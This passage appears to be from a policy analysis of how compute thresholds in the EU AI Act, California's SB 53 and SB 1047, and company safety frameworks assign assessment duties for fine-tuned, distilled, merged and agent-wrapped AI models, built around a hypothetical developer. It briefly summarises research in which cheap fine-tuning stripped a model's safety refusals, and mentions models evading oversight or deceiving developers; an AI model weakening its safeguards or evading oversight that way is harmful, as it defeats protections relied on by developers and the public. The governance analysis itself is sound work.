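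Epoch AI's estimates of the share for reinforcement learning are even lower for two other reasoning models, at under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. But both companies had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning examples, many of them written by other companies' models, so some of the gain came from distillation. The share for reinforcement learning alone therefore understates what it took to produce these models.

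The Allen Institute for AI published both computer time and scores for each stage of its open model Olmo 3, which allows a more direct comparison. According to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, training the base model with 32 billion parameters took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs and then about 37.5 days on 1,024, or roughly 43,300 GPU-days. After releasing a reasoning version, the team continued its reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 GPUs:

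21 × 224 / 43,300 ≈ 0.11.

This 11% is close to the 12% that Osier added to Larch 1.1 to make Larch 1.2. An outsider doing the same work on Olmo would have had to continue for about 64 days to reach the one-third threshold. GPU time is only a rough substitute for FLOP, because chips may work less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

The extra training raised Olmo's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 72.5 to 78.1. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the score rose from 47.6 to 68.1. The score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, barely changed, from 83.5 to 83.3. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the score fell from 58.1 to 56.7, which is within the test's normal variation.

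An earlier stage had improved programming more with much less compute. The team had trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, in runs of at most 18 hours on 64 GPUs. A single run took about 0.1% of the base model's GPU time, not counting the work of producing the answers, and the LiveCodeBench score rose from 75.8 to 81.9. The later stage used about a hundred times as much GPU time and did not raise that score. A rule based on compute would have ranked the later stage higher, even though it did less for programming.

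The share of compute used for reinforcement learning has grown. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models. In July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pre-training. An outsider that used as much compute on reinforcement learning as had gone into the original model's pre-training would be far above the one-third threshold.

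Ord also shows how much an outsider could gain while staying below the one-third threshold. In OpenAI's chart for its reasoning model o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, or roughly 16 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a firm that increased reinforcement learning from 1% of a model's pre-training compute to just under a third, about a 33-fold increase, would gain some 25 points. The rate applies to one test and to the middle of the curve, but it suggests that the one-third rule exempts the part of reinforcement learning that adds the most capability per unit of compute.

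### Distilled models and their teachers

The assumption behind compute rules fails most clearly for distillation. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The original model solved 8 of the 30 math problems in AIME 2024. The fine-tuned model solved 15, or 17 when also made to reason for longer. Its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 49.0% to 59.6%, so the improvement was not limited to math.

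Epoch AI assumes that this type of GPU performs about 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second in large training runs. On that assumption, the fine-tuning took

16 × 26 × 60 × 3 × 10^14 ≈ 7.5 × 10^18 FLOP.

Olmo 3 is about the same size as the Qwen model and took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. If Qwen took the same amount of compute, the one-third threshold would be 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times what the researchers used.

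Even including the compute used by the teacher model, Gemini, the total would be only about 1/3,000 of the threshold. Generating all 59,029 answers would have taken about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, assuming Gemini used 100 billion parameters per token and wrote 10,000 tokens per question.

Pell's fine-tune used about 1/40,000 of the compute behind Larch 1.0, a larger share than the roughly 1/150,000 used in this experiment. Pell's model may still have improved less, because Pell trained it on articles about software flaws, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues used worked solutions from a stronger model. Their choice of examples also mattered a great deal. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial further gain, while training on 1,000 chosen at random, or only for length or variety, gave AIME scores about 30% lower on average than their own selection.

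Distillation does have a limit, because the students in these comparisons did not outperform their teachers. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800,000 examples from R1. It scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, compared with 79.8 for R1, and was further behind on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 62.1 and R1 scored 71.5. Muennighoff and colleagues' model scored 56.7 on AIME, just below its Gemini teacher at 60.0.

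Evaluators should therefore be able to learn a lot about a student model's possible capabilities from a careful assessment of its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend regulating a student whenever its teacher exceeds the compute threshold, even if the student's own training does not.

### Longer reasoning and better tools

Extra reasoning time can produce larger gains than further training. Ord finds that using 100 times as much compute per answer often raises a score from 20% to 80% on reasoning-heavy tests such as AIME. Getting the same improvement from reinforcement learning typically takes 10,000 times as much of it.

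The two methods depend on each other. Ord compared an ordinary Anthropic model with a reasoning model that was probably derived from it. Training improved answers of the same length somewhat, but most of the gain came from reasoning for about 30 times as long, which the training had made productive. Only the training compute counts towards a legal threshold, so most of the gain came from uncounted compute that is used each time the model answers.

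Extra reasoning does not help indefinitely. Muennighoff and colleagues lengthened their model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Performance had levelled off by the sixth time, and adding the word too often could send the model into repetitive loops. In an earlier paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord described such plateaus as the main limit on using longer reasoning to get around compute thresholds. He suggested a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, for models post-trained to benefit from long reasoning.

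Cost is another limit. A company with millions of customers may not be able to afford a hundred times as much compute for every request, but an attacker who wants to break into one valuable target needs that much only for that target.

The effect of tools and scaffolding is harder to measure because companies often change several settings at once. Cursor tested other companies' models with its own agent software and listed the results beside the scores those companies had published. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that a model does by typing commands, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8 in Cursor's test and 77.3 in OpenAI's. OpenAI's safety filters blocked three tasks in Cursor's test, which probably explains only a small part of the difference.

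For comparison, Cursor's Composer 2 scored 14.4 points higher than Kimi K2.5, the model it was built on, in Cursor's own tests. Cursor used about three times Kimi's original compute to achieve this. The gap for GPT-5.3 Codex was nearly as large, with no extra training. This comparison supports the concern about agents like Wick's, though it was not a controlled experiment.

| Change | Added training compute, as a share of the original | Score before and after | Above one third? |
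|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 Gemini answers, plus longer reasoning (Muennighoff and colleagues) | About 0.0007%, taking Olmo 3 as the original | AIME 2024: 26.7 to 56.7 | No |
| Training on pairs of answers (Ettinger and colleagues) | About 0.1% of GPU time | LiveCodeBench: 75.8 to 81.9 | No |
| Extra reinforcement learning (Ettinger and colleagues) | About 11% of GPU time | AIME 2025: 72.5 to 78.1 | No |
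| Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5 (Cursor) | About 300% | Terminal-Bench: 47.3 to 61.7 | Yes |
| A hundred times more compute per answer (Ord) | 0% | AIME: about 20 to 80 | No |

None of these tests measures a dangerous capability. Programming is the closest, since an attacker needs it to find and exploit software flaws, but a gain of six points on LiveCodeBench does not show how much, if at all, a model has improved at hacking.

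### Evidence that large compute still matters

Khatri and colleagues provide the best evidence that the underlying model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. In experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they trained models mainly on mathematics problems and found that the gains followed an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

Here R(C) is the share of problems the model solves after reinforcement learning with compute C, R₀ is the share it solved at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made three quarters of the gain at three times C_mid and nine tenths at nine times. Further training then adds very little, but a larger model trained in the same way had a higher ceiling. A developer whose model is near its ceiling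 may therefore need a larger one, which usually means another expensive pre-training run.

However, Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling for one model from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing its final layer at higher numerical precision. Compute thresholds are not designed to detect this kind of improvement.

Comparisons across several generations of models also support the use of compute. *10x more training compute 5x greater task length kind of*, a post on the forum LessWrong, roughly estimates that models trained with ten times as much compute can handle tasks five times as long. If that trend applied to modifications, adding a third to a model's compute would lengthen the tasks it could handle by only about 22%, and the EU's threshold would look reasonable. But one reader replied that two reasoning models, R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were above the trend set by earlier models. Both had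 the kind of training in which a small addition of compute adds more capability than average.

Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow a millionfold to match the gain from one model generation to the next, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about a hundredfold increase in pre-training compute. He concluded in November 2025 that the period of large gains from little extra compute was nearly over. Models have improved a lot since then, as Astra's hacking results show, but we can't tell from this how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

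Cursor's experience fits both sides. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5, which Cursor built from another company's model, Kimi, came third on an independent index of coding agents. But this took several times the compute originally used to train Kimi. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute, and it expects a major leap. It would have no reason to do that if a little more fine-tuning could produce the same result.

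### Bringing out ability or adding it

Defenders of compute thresholds can argue that light training mostly brings out abilities a model already had. If so, a thorough assessment of the original model should have found them. Researchers test whether training only brings out existing abilities by giving a model K attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, a measure called best-of-K. If training raises the average score but not best-of-K, the model has become more reliable but can't solve anything new.

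Cursor notes that a growing number of studies have reached that conclusion about reinforcement learning. But when Cursor trained Composer 2, both measures rose, which suggests that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) cites another project, ProRL, in which prolonged reinforcement learning produced new reasoning strategies even in fairly small models. The amount of training may partly explain the difference. Composer 2 was a very large modification, so its results do not show that a small one would add new abilities.

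The 1,000 examples that Muennighoff and colleagues used are more likely to have brought out ability than added it, since they contain little mathematics compared with the text Qwen had already been trained on. But an assessor could easily have missed that ability. Even when the researchers sampled up to 64 answers to each question from the original model and took the most common one, it scored lower than the fine-tuned version. To find the ability, an assessor would have had to fine-tune the model on similar examples or search all its attempts for a correct answer.

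The distinction also matters less for some threats than for others. Suppose Larch 1.0 can produce a working attack on a computer network in one attempt out of 20. An attacker who can test each result automatically has a 92% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts, because

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

Training the model to succeed half the time would save this attacker some money but add little danger. A novice trying to make a biological weapon could not test 50 sets of instructions so easily, and a mistake might waste months of work. In that person's hands, a model that is usually right is far more dangerous than one that is occasionally right, even if both have the same underlying ability.

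Fine-tuning can also increase risk without improving a model's abilities. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, point out that an outside developer may weaken the original developer's safety features. If Osier had relied on Larch's refusals when deciding to publish the weights, a fine-tune that used almost no compute could invalidate Osier's reasons for accepting the risk.

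## Which derivatives no rule assesses or assigns to anyone

Whether anyone has to assess a modified model for dangerous capabilities depends mostly on who modified it. A company that updates its own model nearly always has some duty to assess it, although it usually decides when. If an outsider fine-tunes an open model with 1% of its original training compute, or merges it with another open model, none of the four company frameworks, the EU AI Act and SB 53 clearly requires anyone to assess the result.

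Eight cases show where the rules' coverage ends. In each one, a member of the Larch family has just become able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The rules are most likely to cover this kind of case, because all of them treat such help as a grave danger. Cases about cyberattacks would reveal more gaps, since Anthropic's rules on extra analyses omit cyberattacks and SB 53 counts only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Osier has signed the EU Code of Practice, is a large frontier developer in California, and follows each of the four company frameworks in turn. An answer is marked "inferred" if it follows from the wording although no clause states it, and "disputed" if the wording supports more than one answer.

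### A checkpoint inside the company

Suppose Osier's staff use a new, unreleased Larch checkpoint for several months. Google DeepMind's framework requires adequate security for the weights of a model that has reached a weapons threshold, but it doesn't require a review of how employees use the model, because the company reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with employees who might misuse it. Anthropic's rules on internal models also leave out weapons. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only at its Critical threshold, while the ability to help novices make known weapons falls under the lower High threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades human oversight.

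The argument about employees is plausible for biological weapons, which few people want to build. But Osier can apply the right level of security only if it knows the checkpoint has reached the threshold, and it may not yet have run the tests that would show this.

The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. This exemption may not cover all internal use. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, lists internal use as a way of placing a model on the market if the internal process is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Using the checkpoint to run customer support for Larch might therefore count as placing it on the market. Larch is also already on the market, and the Commission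 treats every later checkpoint of Larch as the same model, so the exemption should no longer apply to those checkpoints (inferred).

The exemption would still cover the early checkpoints of an entirely new model. The European Commission might know that such a model existed, because a provider has to notify it within two weeks of estimating that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP, even if training has not finished. But the provider only has to show how much compute it expects to use, not what the model can do.

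SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model that is only used internally, because internal use is not deployment. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally". The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risks from internal use, so a company that has made no assessment has nothing to send.

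Astra is a real example of a dangerous model inside a company. OpenAI restricted work with it because it might have reached the Critical threshold. The company's *Preparedness Framework* applies to development only at that threshold, so a model that had only reached the High threshold would not have triggered the same rule.

### Small updates and new tools

All the rules cover a small update to a released model, such as Larch 1.1. Most would also require a new assessment if the developer knew that the update had crossed a threshold. Google DeepMind's glossary gives crossing a threshold as an example of a material increase, Meta names it as a trigger, and the EU Code requires a full assessment before release after a material change in capabilities. Under SB 53, a version with a new weapons ability would probably count as "substantially modified" and need a new report (inferred). But a developer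 normally learns of such an ability by assessing the model, so it must first suspect a change.

OpenAI cites its frequent releases as a reason for using evaluations that it can run at scale. Automated tests on every version would narrow the gap if they covered the ability that had changed. Anthropic's schedule for Risk Reports and the EU Code's six-monthly updates also help, because they set dates for reviewing released versions even if nobody suspects a problem. The Code does allow exceptions.

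SB 53 has no such date. Anthropic has proposed broader transparency rules under which developers would update their system cards for "substantially modified" models. A law that copied this wording would need to define "substantially modified", which SB 53 does not do.

Suppose Osier leaves the weights of Larch 1.2 unchanged but uses the model to build an agent that searches the scientific literature and plans experiments. Meta's and OpenAI's frameworks would cover the agent if its tools added enough capability, while Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's do not name new tools as a trigger. Google DeepMind relies on earlier tests of the model with similar software, and how well those tests cover the agent depends largely on how well the company predicted what people would build. For automated AI research, Google DeepMind expects a sharp acceleration to come from whole systems of models and workflows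 "rather than the model alone".

The answer changes if Wick builds the agent. Company frameworks mainly cover the developer's own products. For example, OpenAI's rule on updating reports refers to riskier integration into "OpenAI's systems". The EU Code goes further. If Osier learns that others are using Larch in materially riskier ways, the Code gives it grounds to reassess the model. Wick has no duties for the model, and its agent's status as a high-risk system depends on uses such as hiring or credit scoring, not on weapons. SB 53 requires no new report from anyone, because nobody has modified the model (inferred).

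### A distilled model trained with 10^25 FLOP

Osier could make a stronger Larch Mini by training it on 33 trillion tokens of Larch 1.2's outputs instead of 20 trillion. The training would take

6 × 5 × 10^10 parameters × 3.3 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 10^25 FLOP.

The EU presumes systemic risk only above 10^25 FLOP, so the exactly 10^25 FLOP used to train the stronger Mini would not trigger the presumption alone. But Osier must also count the compute it used to produce the outputs, unless they are publicly accessible. That adds 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total of about 7.6 × 10^25 puts the stronger Mini in the systemic-risk class, so Osier must assess it.

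If the outputs were public, the total would be only 10^25. The European Commission could still designate the model as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models. But a provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold has the extra duties from that moment, whereas a designated model's provider has them only once the Commission has informed it of the designation. Until then, the provider could sell the stronger Mini without having to assess it for systemic risk.

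Osier might also exceed the threshold but persuade the European Commission that Mini is too weak to belong in the class, which would end the extra duties. If the facts behind that decision later changed substantially, Osier would have to notify the Commission again. An update that gave Mini the ability to help with weapons would presumably be such a change (inferred), but Osier would again have to notice the new ability.

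SB 53 does not cover the stronger Mini, because even 7.6 × 10^25 operations is below the law's threshold of 10^26. Osier is a large frontier developer, but its duties to publish reports and follow a framework apply only to its frontier models, so it could release Mini in California without a transparency report.

The company frameworks handle Mini better. Anthropic's next Risk Report would include Mini because the report covers every publicly deployed model. Meta's framework could cover Mini based on its capabilities, regardless of its compute. Google DeepMind and OpenAI leave more to their own judgement.

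### Fine-tunes and merges by outsiders

Suppose Pell later has more money and fine-tunes Larch 1.0 on biology, using 1% of the model's original training compute. That is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what the Allen Institute for AI used to pre-train its Olmo 3 model.

No company framework requires anyone to assess Pell's model. It would be a version of Larch under Google DeepMind's definition, because its base capabilities come mainly from the same training run. But Google DeepMind's duty to assess later versions covers only its own releases (inferred). Anthropic limits its Risk Reports to the risks of "Anthropic's models and actions".

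Under the EU's one-third test, Pell would have to use more than 33 times as much compute to become a provider. If it had spent the same 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP training a new language model, it would normally have been the provider of a general-purpose model and would have had to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. It has neither duty because it started from a far more capable model. This conclusion is disputed, because the Commission could argue that a new weapons ability is a significant change regardless of compute. The Commission's power to designate models probably doesn't cover Pell's copy, because Larch is already in the systemic-risk class and the copy is not legally a separate model (inferred).

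Pell's copy is probably a frontier model under California's SB 53, but Pell has no duties under that law because it used only 2.4% of the compute that would make it a frontier developer.

A merge needs even less compute. People merge models by combining their weights directly, and the simplest method takes the average of each pair:

w = (w₁ + w₂) / 2.

Merging usually works only for models with a common ancestor, such as two fine-tuned copies of Larch 1.0. If one copy was strong in virology and the other in planning laboratory work, the merged model might have both skills. Merging two models with a trillion weights each takes a trillion additions and a trillion divisions, or 2 × 10^12 operations. The threshold at which a modifier of Larch 1.0 becomes a provider is about 40 trillion times higher.

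If an unnamed group publishes the merge, it is also hard to say who would be responsible. Freshfields says that a developer who uploads a model to another company's site remains the provider, so the site does not take over the duties. For a joint project, the provider is usually the coordinator, but sometimes the whole group. A model counts as being on the EU market only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. Hobbyists who give away a merge may therefore fall outside the Act (inferred). SB 53 does not cover them, because none of them used anywhere near 10^26 operations.

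The registry in *Witness Overlap* shows that outsiders often fine-tune open models. They also merge them. In November 2023, a developer using the name alpindale published Goliath 120B, which combines layers from two fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2. These examples show how easily people make derivatives, but there is no reason to think any of the models crossed a dangerous capability threshold.

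### Fine-tuning through the developer's API

Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an API, which connects the customer's software to the developer's servers. The customer supplies examples and the developer's servers do the training, so the weights never leave those servers. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. The model then complied with nearly any harmful request. The fine-tuning removed safeguards that a developer may have relied on, but taught the model no new skills.

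OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers the decision to let people fine-tune a model if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, so it calls for an assessment when the fine-tuning service opens but not for each customer's model. Read literally, Google DeepMind's wording would require a check on every customer's model, because each is a version of the original produced by a round of post-training on the company's own servers (inferred). The company probably did not have customers' fine-tuning in mind. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover publicly deployed models, so they leave out a customer's private version.

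In the EU, Osier might count as the modifier because it keeps control of the weights. It would then have to assess the customer's version after a material change. If Osier isn't the modifier, the one-third test applies to the customer, and almost no customer would meet it. Under SB 53, Osier might need a transparency report, because making the fine-tuned model available to a third party looks like deploying a substantially modified version. Osier could reply that the customer made the modification and that its report on Larch already covered a model that others could modify (disputed).

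Osier is much better placed than the customer to do the assessment, because it can examine the training data, test the resulting model and stop serving it. It can't do any of these things with Pell's downloaded copy.

### A model that its developer keeps out of Europe

An American developer can be the provider of a model in the EU without selling anything there. If Osier supplies the model Larch to Wick in the United States, and Wick sells an agent built on it in France, Osier is generally still the model's provider, according to Freshfields. Wick becomes the provider only if Osier has clearly excluded such use.

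Wick would then have to assess a model it did not train. It would have to notify the Commission of Larch's training compute, to two significant figures, and explain how it estimated the number. It would also take on the other duties for a model with systemic risk. A firm that has downloaded open weights could run evaluations, but it could not retrain the model with anything like Osier's resources or secure copies that other people already had.

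The rule keeps someone responsible for a product on the EU market despite a developer's exclusion. If the developer has no safety framework and no duties in California, Wick's assessment might be the only one any rule requires. But the rule, as Freshfields describes it, concerns firms that integrate the model into a system. A firm that only offered Europeans the original weights might not be a provider, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed (inferred). A European who downloaded the weights for private use would not be placing them on the market.

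Some licences already exclude the EU. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models forbids use outside a defined territory, which leaves out the EU. Meta's terms for Llama 4, released in April 2025, grant no rights in its multimodal models to people living in the EU or companies based there, but they exempt end users of products that incorporate the models. An American company may therefore sell Europeans a product built on Llama 4, so Meta has probably not excluded the EU clearly enough to stop being the provider (inferred). Tencent's wording comes much closer to a clear exclusion.

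Excluding the EU from a release does not change what the other rules require. SB 53's definition of deployment has no exception for such releases, and Google DeepMind's framework requires an assessment before a new model's first external release anywhere.

### The cases compared

Each answer in the table begins with its result. "Developer decides" means a duty exists but depends on the developer's own judgement of a change or risk.

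| Case | Company frameworks | EU law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkpoint used only internally | Developer decides; Google DeepMind and Anthropic have no rule on internal use for weapons | Not covered before a model's first release (research exemption, disputed); developer decides afterwards (inferred) | Developer decides, through its own framework; no public report, because internal use is not deployment |
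| 2. Small update | Developer decides whether the gain is material or significant | Developer decides whether the change is material; the Code also requires six-monthly reports | Developer decides whether the version is "substantially modified" |
| 3a. Osier's own agent, unchanged model | Assessment due at Meta and OpenAI if the gain is large enough; no new assessment due at Google DeepMind or Anthropic | Assessment due if access to tools has changed materially (Code) | Unclear whether tools alone can modify a model |
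| 3b. Wick's agent, unchanged model | Not covered (inferred) | Developer decides, if it learns of the agent (Code) | No new report due (inferred) |
| 4. Distilled model, 10^25 FLOP | Developer decides; Anthropic includes it in the next Risk Report | Assessment due if the teacher's outputs are private; otherwise not covered until the Commission designates the model | Not covered, because it is below 10^26 |
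| 5. Outsider's fine-tune, 1% of compute | Nobody responsible | Nobody responsible (one-third test, disputed) | Nobody responsible (definition of "frontier developer") |
| 6. Merge by an unnamed group | Nobody responsible | Nobody responsible (one-third test, inferred) | Nobody responsible (definition of "frontier developer") |
| 7. Customer's fine-tune through an API | No new assessment due for each customer at OpenAI; unclear at Google DeepMind | Developer decides if it counts as the modifier; otherwise nobody responsible (disputed) | Developer decides if it counts as deploying the new version (disputed) |
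| 8. Developer excludes the EU | Assessment due as usual | Assessment due from the firm that builds the model into a product for the EU | Report due as usual |

None of these rules makes anyone responsible for an outsider's fine-tune or merge, but the reasons differ. Company frameworks bind only the companies that wrote them. The Commission looks at how much compute the modifier used relative to the original model, while California looks at the total compute the developer itself used. Lawmakers could remove one of these obstacles without removing the others. This gap is the most serious because fine-tuning with far less than 1% of the original compute has greatly improved models at some tasks.

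All the rules also leave small updates largely to the developer's judgement. This probably affects many more releases from leading companies, but the developer at least has a duty to assess its models, and the weights and staff to do it. The EU Code reduces the problem most, because it has regular reports and the AI Office can examine the developer's reasons.

A rule can also cover a model without requiring a new assessment, as Google DeepMind's framework does for Osier's own agent and OpenAI's does for later customers' fine-tunes. The lack of a new assessment does little harm if the original one accounted for the change, and a developer can often account in advance for tools it plans to build itself.

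Other gaps exist in only one set of rules. Only SB 53 leaves out distilled models regardless of where their training data came from. Only EU law has the research exemption and transfers duties to the firm that brings an excluded model to Europe.

### Testing likely fine-tunes in advance

If nobody has to assess Pell's model, Osier could try to find out beforehand what someone like Pell might make. OpenAI did this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make it. For biology, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, it trained the model as a coding agent on security challenges.

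The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold in both areas. gpt-oss might have slightly increased what open models could do in biology, but not substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

This kind of test addresses much of the problem in Pell's case. Osier can copy a 1% fine-tune with about 1% of the compute it used for training, and it has more expertise than most outsiders. If each GPU performs 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the work would take about 2.2 million GPU-hours. That is expensive, but a company that has just used a hundred times as much compute can probably afford it for one or two of the worst dangers.

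The test cannot cover everything that people may do later. An outsider might use a better training method, merge the model with another, or fine-tune it on answers from a stronger teacher model that did not exist when Osier ran its test. If Osier later finds it was wrong, it cannot recall the weights. It could still repeat the test as methods improve, and use the results to warn governments and other developers and to decide whether to publish its next model.

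The company frameworks encourage such caution without clearly requiring this test. Google DeepMind says its assessments must allow for outsiders who put far more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. When it reviews safeguards, it may also consider how much a model could improve after the assessment. But for a model past a critical threshold, it can accept the lack of security that comes with open weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It does not explicitly require that judgement to take account of a malicious fine-tune.

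### Incident reports, whistleblowers and liability

Incident reporting rarely helps before someone gets hurt, because SB 53 requires a report only after harm has occurred, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. According to the committee analysis for the California State Assembly, late amendments limited some kinds of incident to cases where harm has occurred.

Even after an attack, it may be unclear who has to report it. A frontier developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models". If a terrorist had used Pell's fine-tune, Osier could argue that the model was no longer its own, and Pell is not a frontier developer (disputed). For the stronger Mini, AGORA's text encourages but does not require a report, because Mini is below 10^26. Members of the public can also report incidents, which may be the only way for the state to hear about a dangerous merge. The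 Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public.

The EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Pell is not one, so any report would have to come from Osier, which would first have to learn of the attack and accept that it involved Larch.

SB 53's whistleblower protections are broader and can apply before any harm occurs. They cover dangers from any foundation model, even one below the compute threshold. If a safety employee at Osier had reasonable cause to believe that the stronger Mini, or an unreleased checkpoint, posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, they could tell the Attorney General, and Osier could not lawfully retaliate. Pell's employees lack this protection because it binds only frontier developers.

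General liability law has no compute threshold either. SB 53 leaves existing rights and remedies intact, and the European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law. So Pell could be sued over a model it had no duty to assess. In a negligence case, the victims would normally have to show that Pell or Osier failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injuries. That could be hard if a criminal had chosen to use the model and each company blamed the other. Proof that Osier had never tested for an obvious kind of fine-tune would strengthen the case against it. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, may show how far courts will apply general law to AI incidents.

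The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats a firm as a manufacturer if the firm substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then makes it available. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. Pell's 1% fine-tune might well meet that test. However, if Osier had foreseen this fine-tune and tested for it, Pell could argue that the modification was not substantial and that Osier was still the only manufacturer (inferred). Osier would then have a legal reason to avoid examining closely what others might do with its model.

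The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Hobbyists who merged two models and gave the result away would probably not be liable under it. In any other lawsuit, the victims would first have to identify the hobbyists.

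## Other ways to assign responsibility for derivatives

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed rules that would have made someone responsible for Pell's fine-tune, Larch Mini or Wick's agent. Some keep the original developer responsible for what others make from its model. Others regulate the modifier, the company as a whole, or any model with a measured dangerous ability.

### Keeping the original developer answerable

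California came close to adopting such a rule in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It defined a "covered model derivative" as any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model;
- a copy that someone has changed after training by means other than fine-tuning;
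- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million;
- a copy combined with other software.

A fine-tune that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million was a new covered model, and the firm that made it became its developer.

The original developer would have remained responsible for derivatives below that threshold, including those made by strangers. Before training Larch, Osier would have had to write a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The procedure would have had to address what people might do to the model after training. Before release, Osier would have had to take reasonable care to prevent Larch and its derivatives from causing such harm, and it could not have released Larch if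 an unreasonable risk remained.

This would have closed several gaps in the current rules. Wick's agent is a copy of Larch combined with other software, and a merge of two Larch copies is a copy changed by means other than fine-tuning (inferred), so Osier would have had to consider both in advance. The rule also works fairly well for chains of modifiers. If three firms in turn each added 2.9 × 10^25 operations to Larch 1.0, none would become a developer unless a court added their operations together, but Osier would still be responsible for the last model. The drawback is that Osier may not know the third firm exists.

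Larch Mini would not have been covered, because it is not a copy of Larch and its own training stays below 10^26 operations. The model whose training was shared by two firms, Sedge and Burr, would probably not have been covered either, because Sedge's model was below the threshold and so Burr was not fine-tuning a covered model.

The $10 million condition creates an odd gap because, read literally, it means that a cheap fine-tune is not a derivative at all. An earlier version of the bill, as Foley & Lardner (2024) summarised it in July, treated any fine-tune below 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative. The definition of a new covered model also lacked the cost condition at one stage, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Lawmakers then added the condition to both definitions. In the definition of a covered model, it protects firms whose fine-tuning is cheap.

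Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour and performs 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Then $10 million buys

(10^7 / 2) × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 = 5.4 × 10^24 operations.

Pell's biology fine-tune, at 1% of Larch's compute, would cost about $4.4 million and Larch 1.1 about $9.3 million, so neither would meet the definition of a derivative. At $2.50 an hour, Larch 1.1 would cost $11.6 million and would meet it. Excluding cheaper fine-tunes was probably a drafting slip, since they are the most common kind. It might have mattered little in practice, because Osier's testing procedure had to cover "post-training modifications", which the bill defined to include fine-tuning at any cost.

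### The open-source objection

Critics of the bill objected that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control what strangers do with them. Osier could not watch Pell's training, restore the safeguards Pell removed or switch off Pell's copy. If Osier might still be liable for the result, its safest choice would be not to publish weights, and the researchers and small firms that depend on free models would lose access to them.

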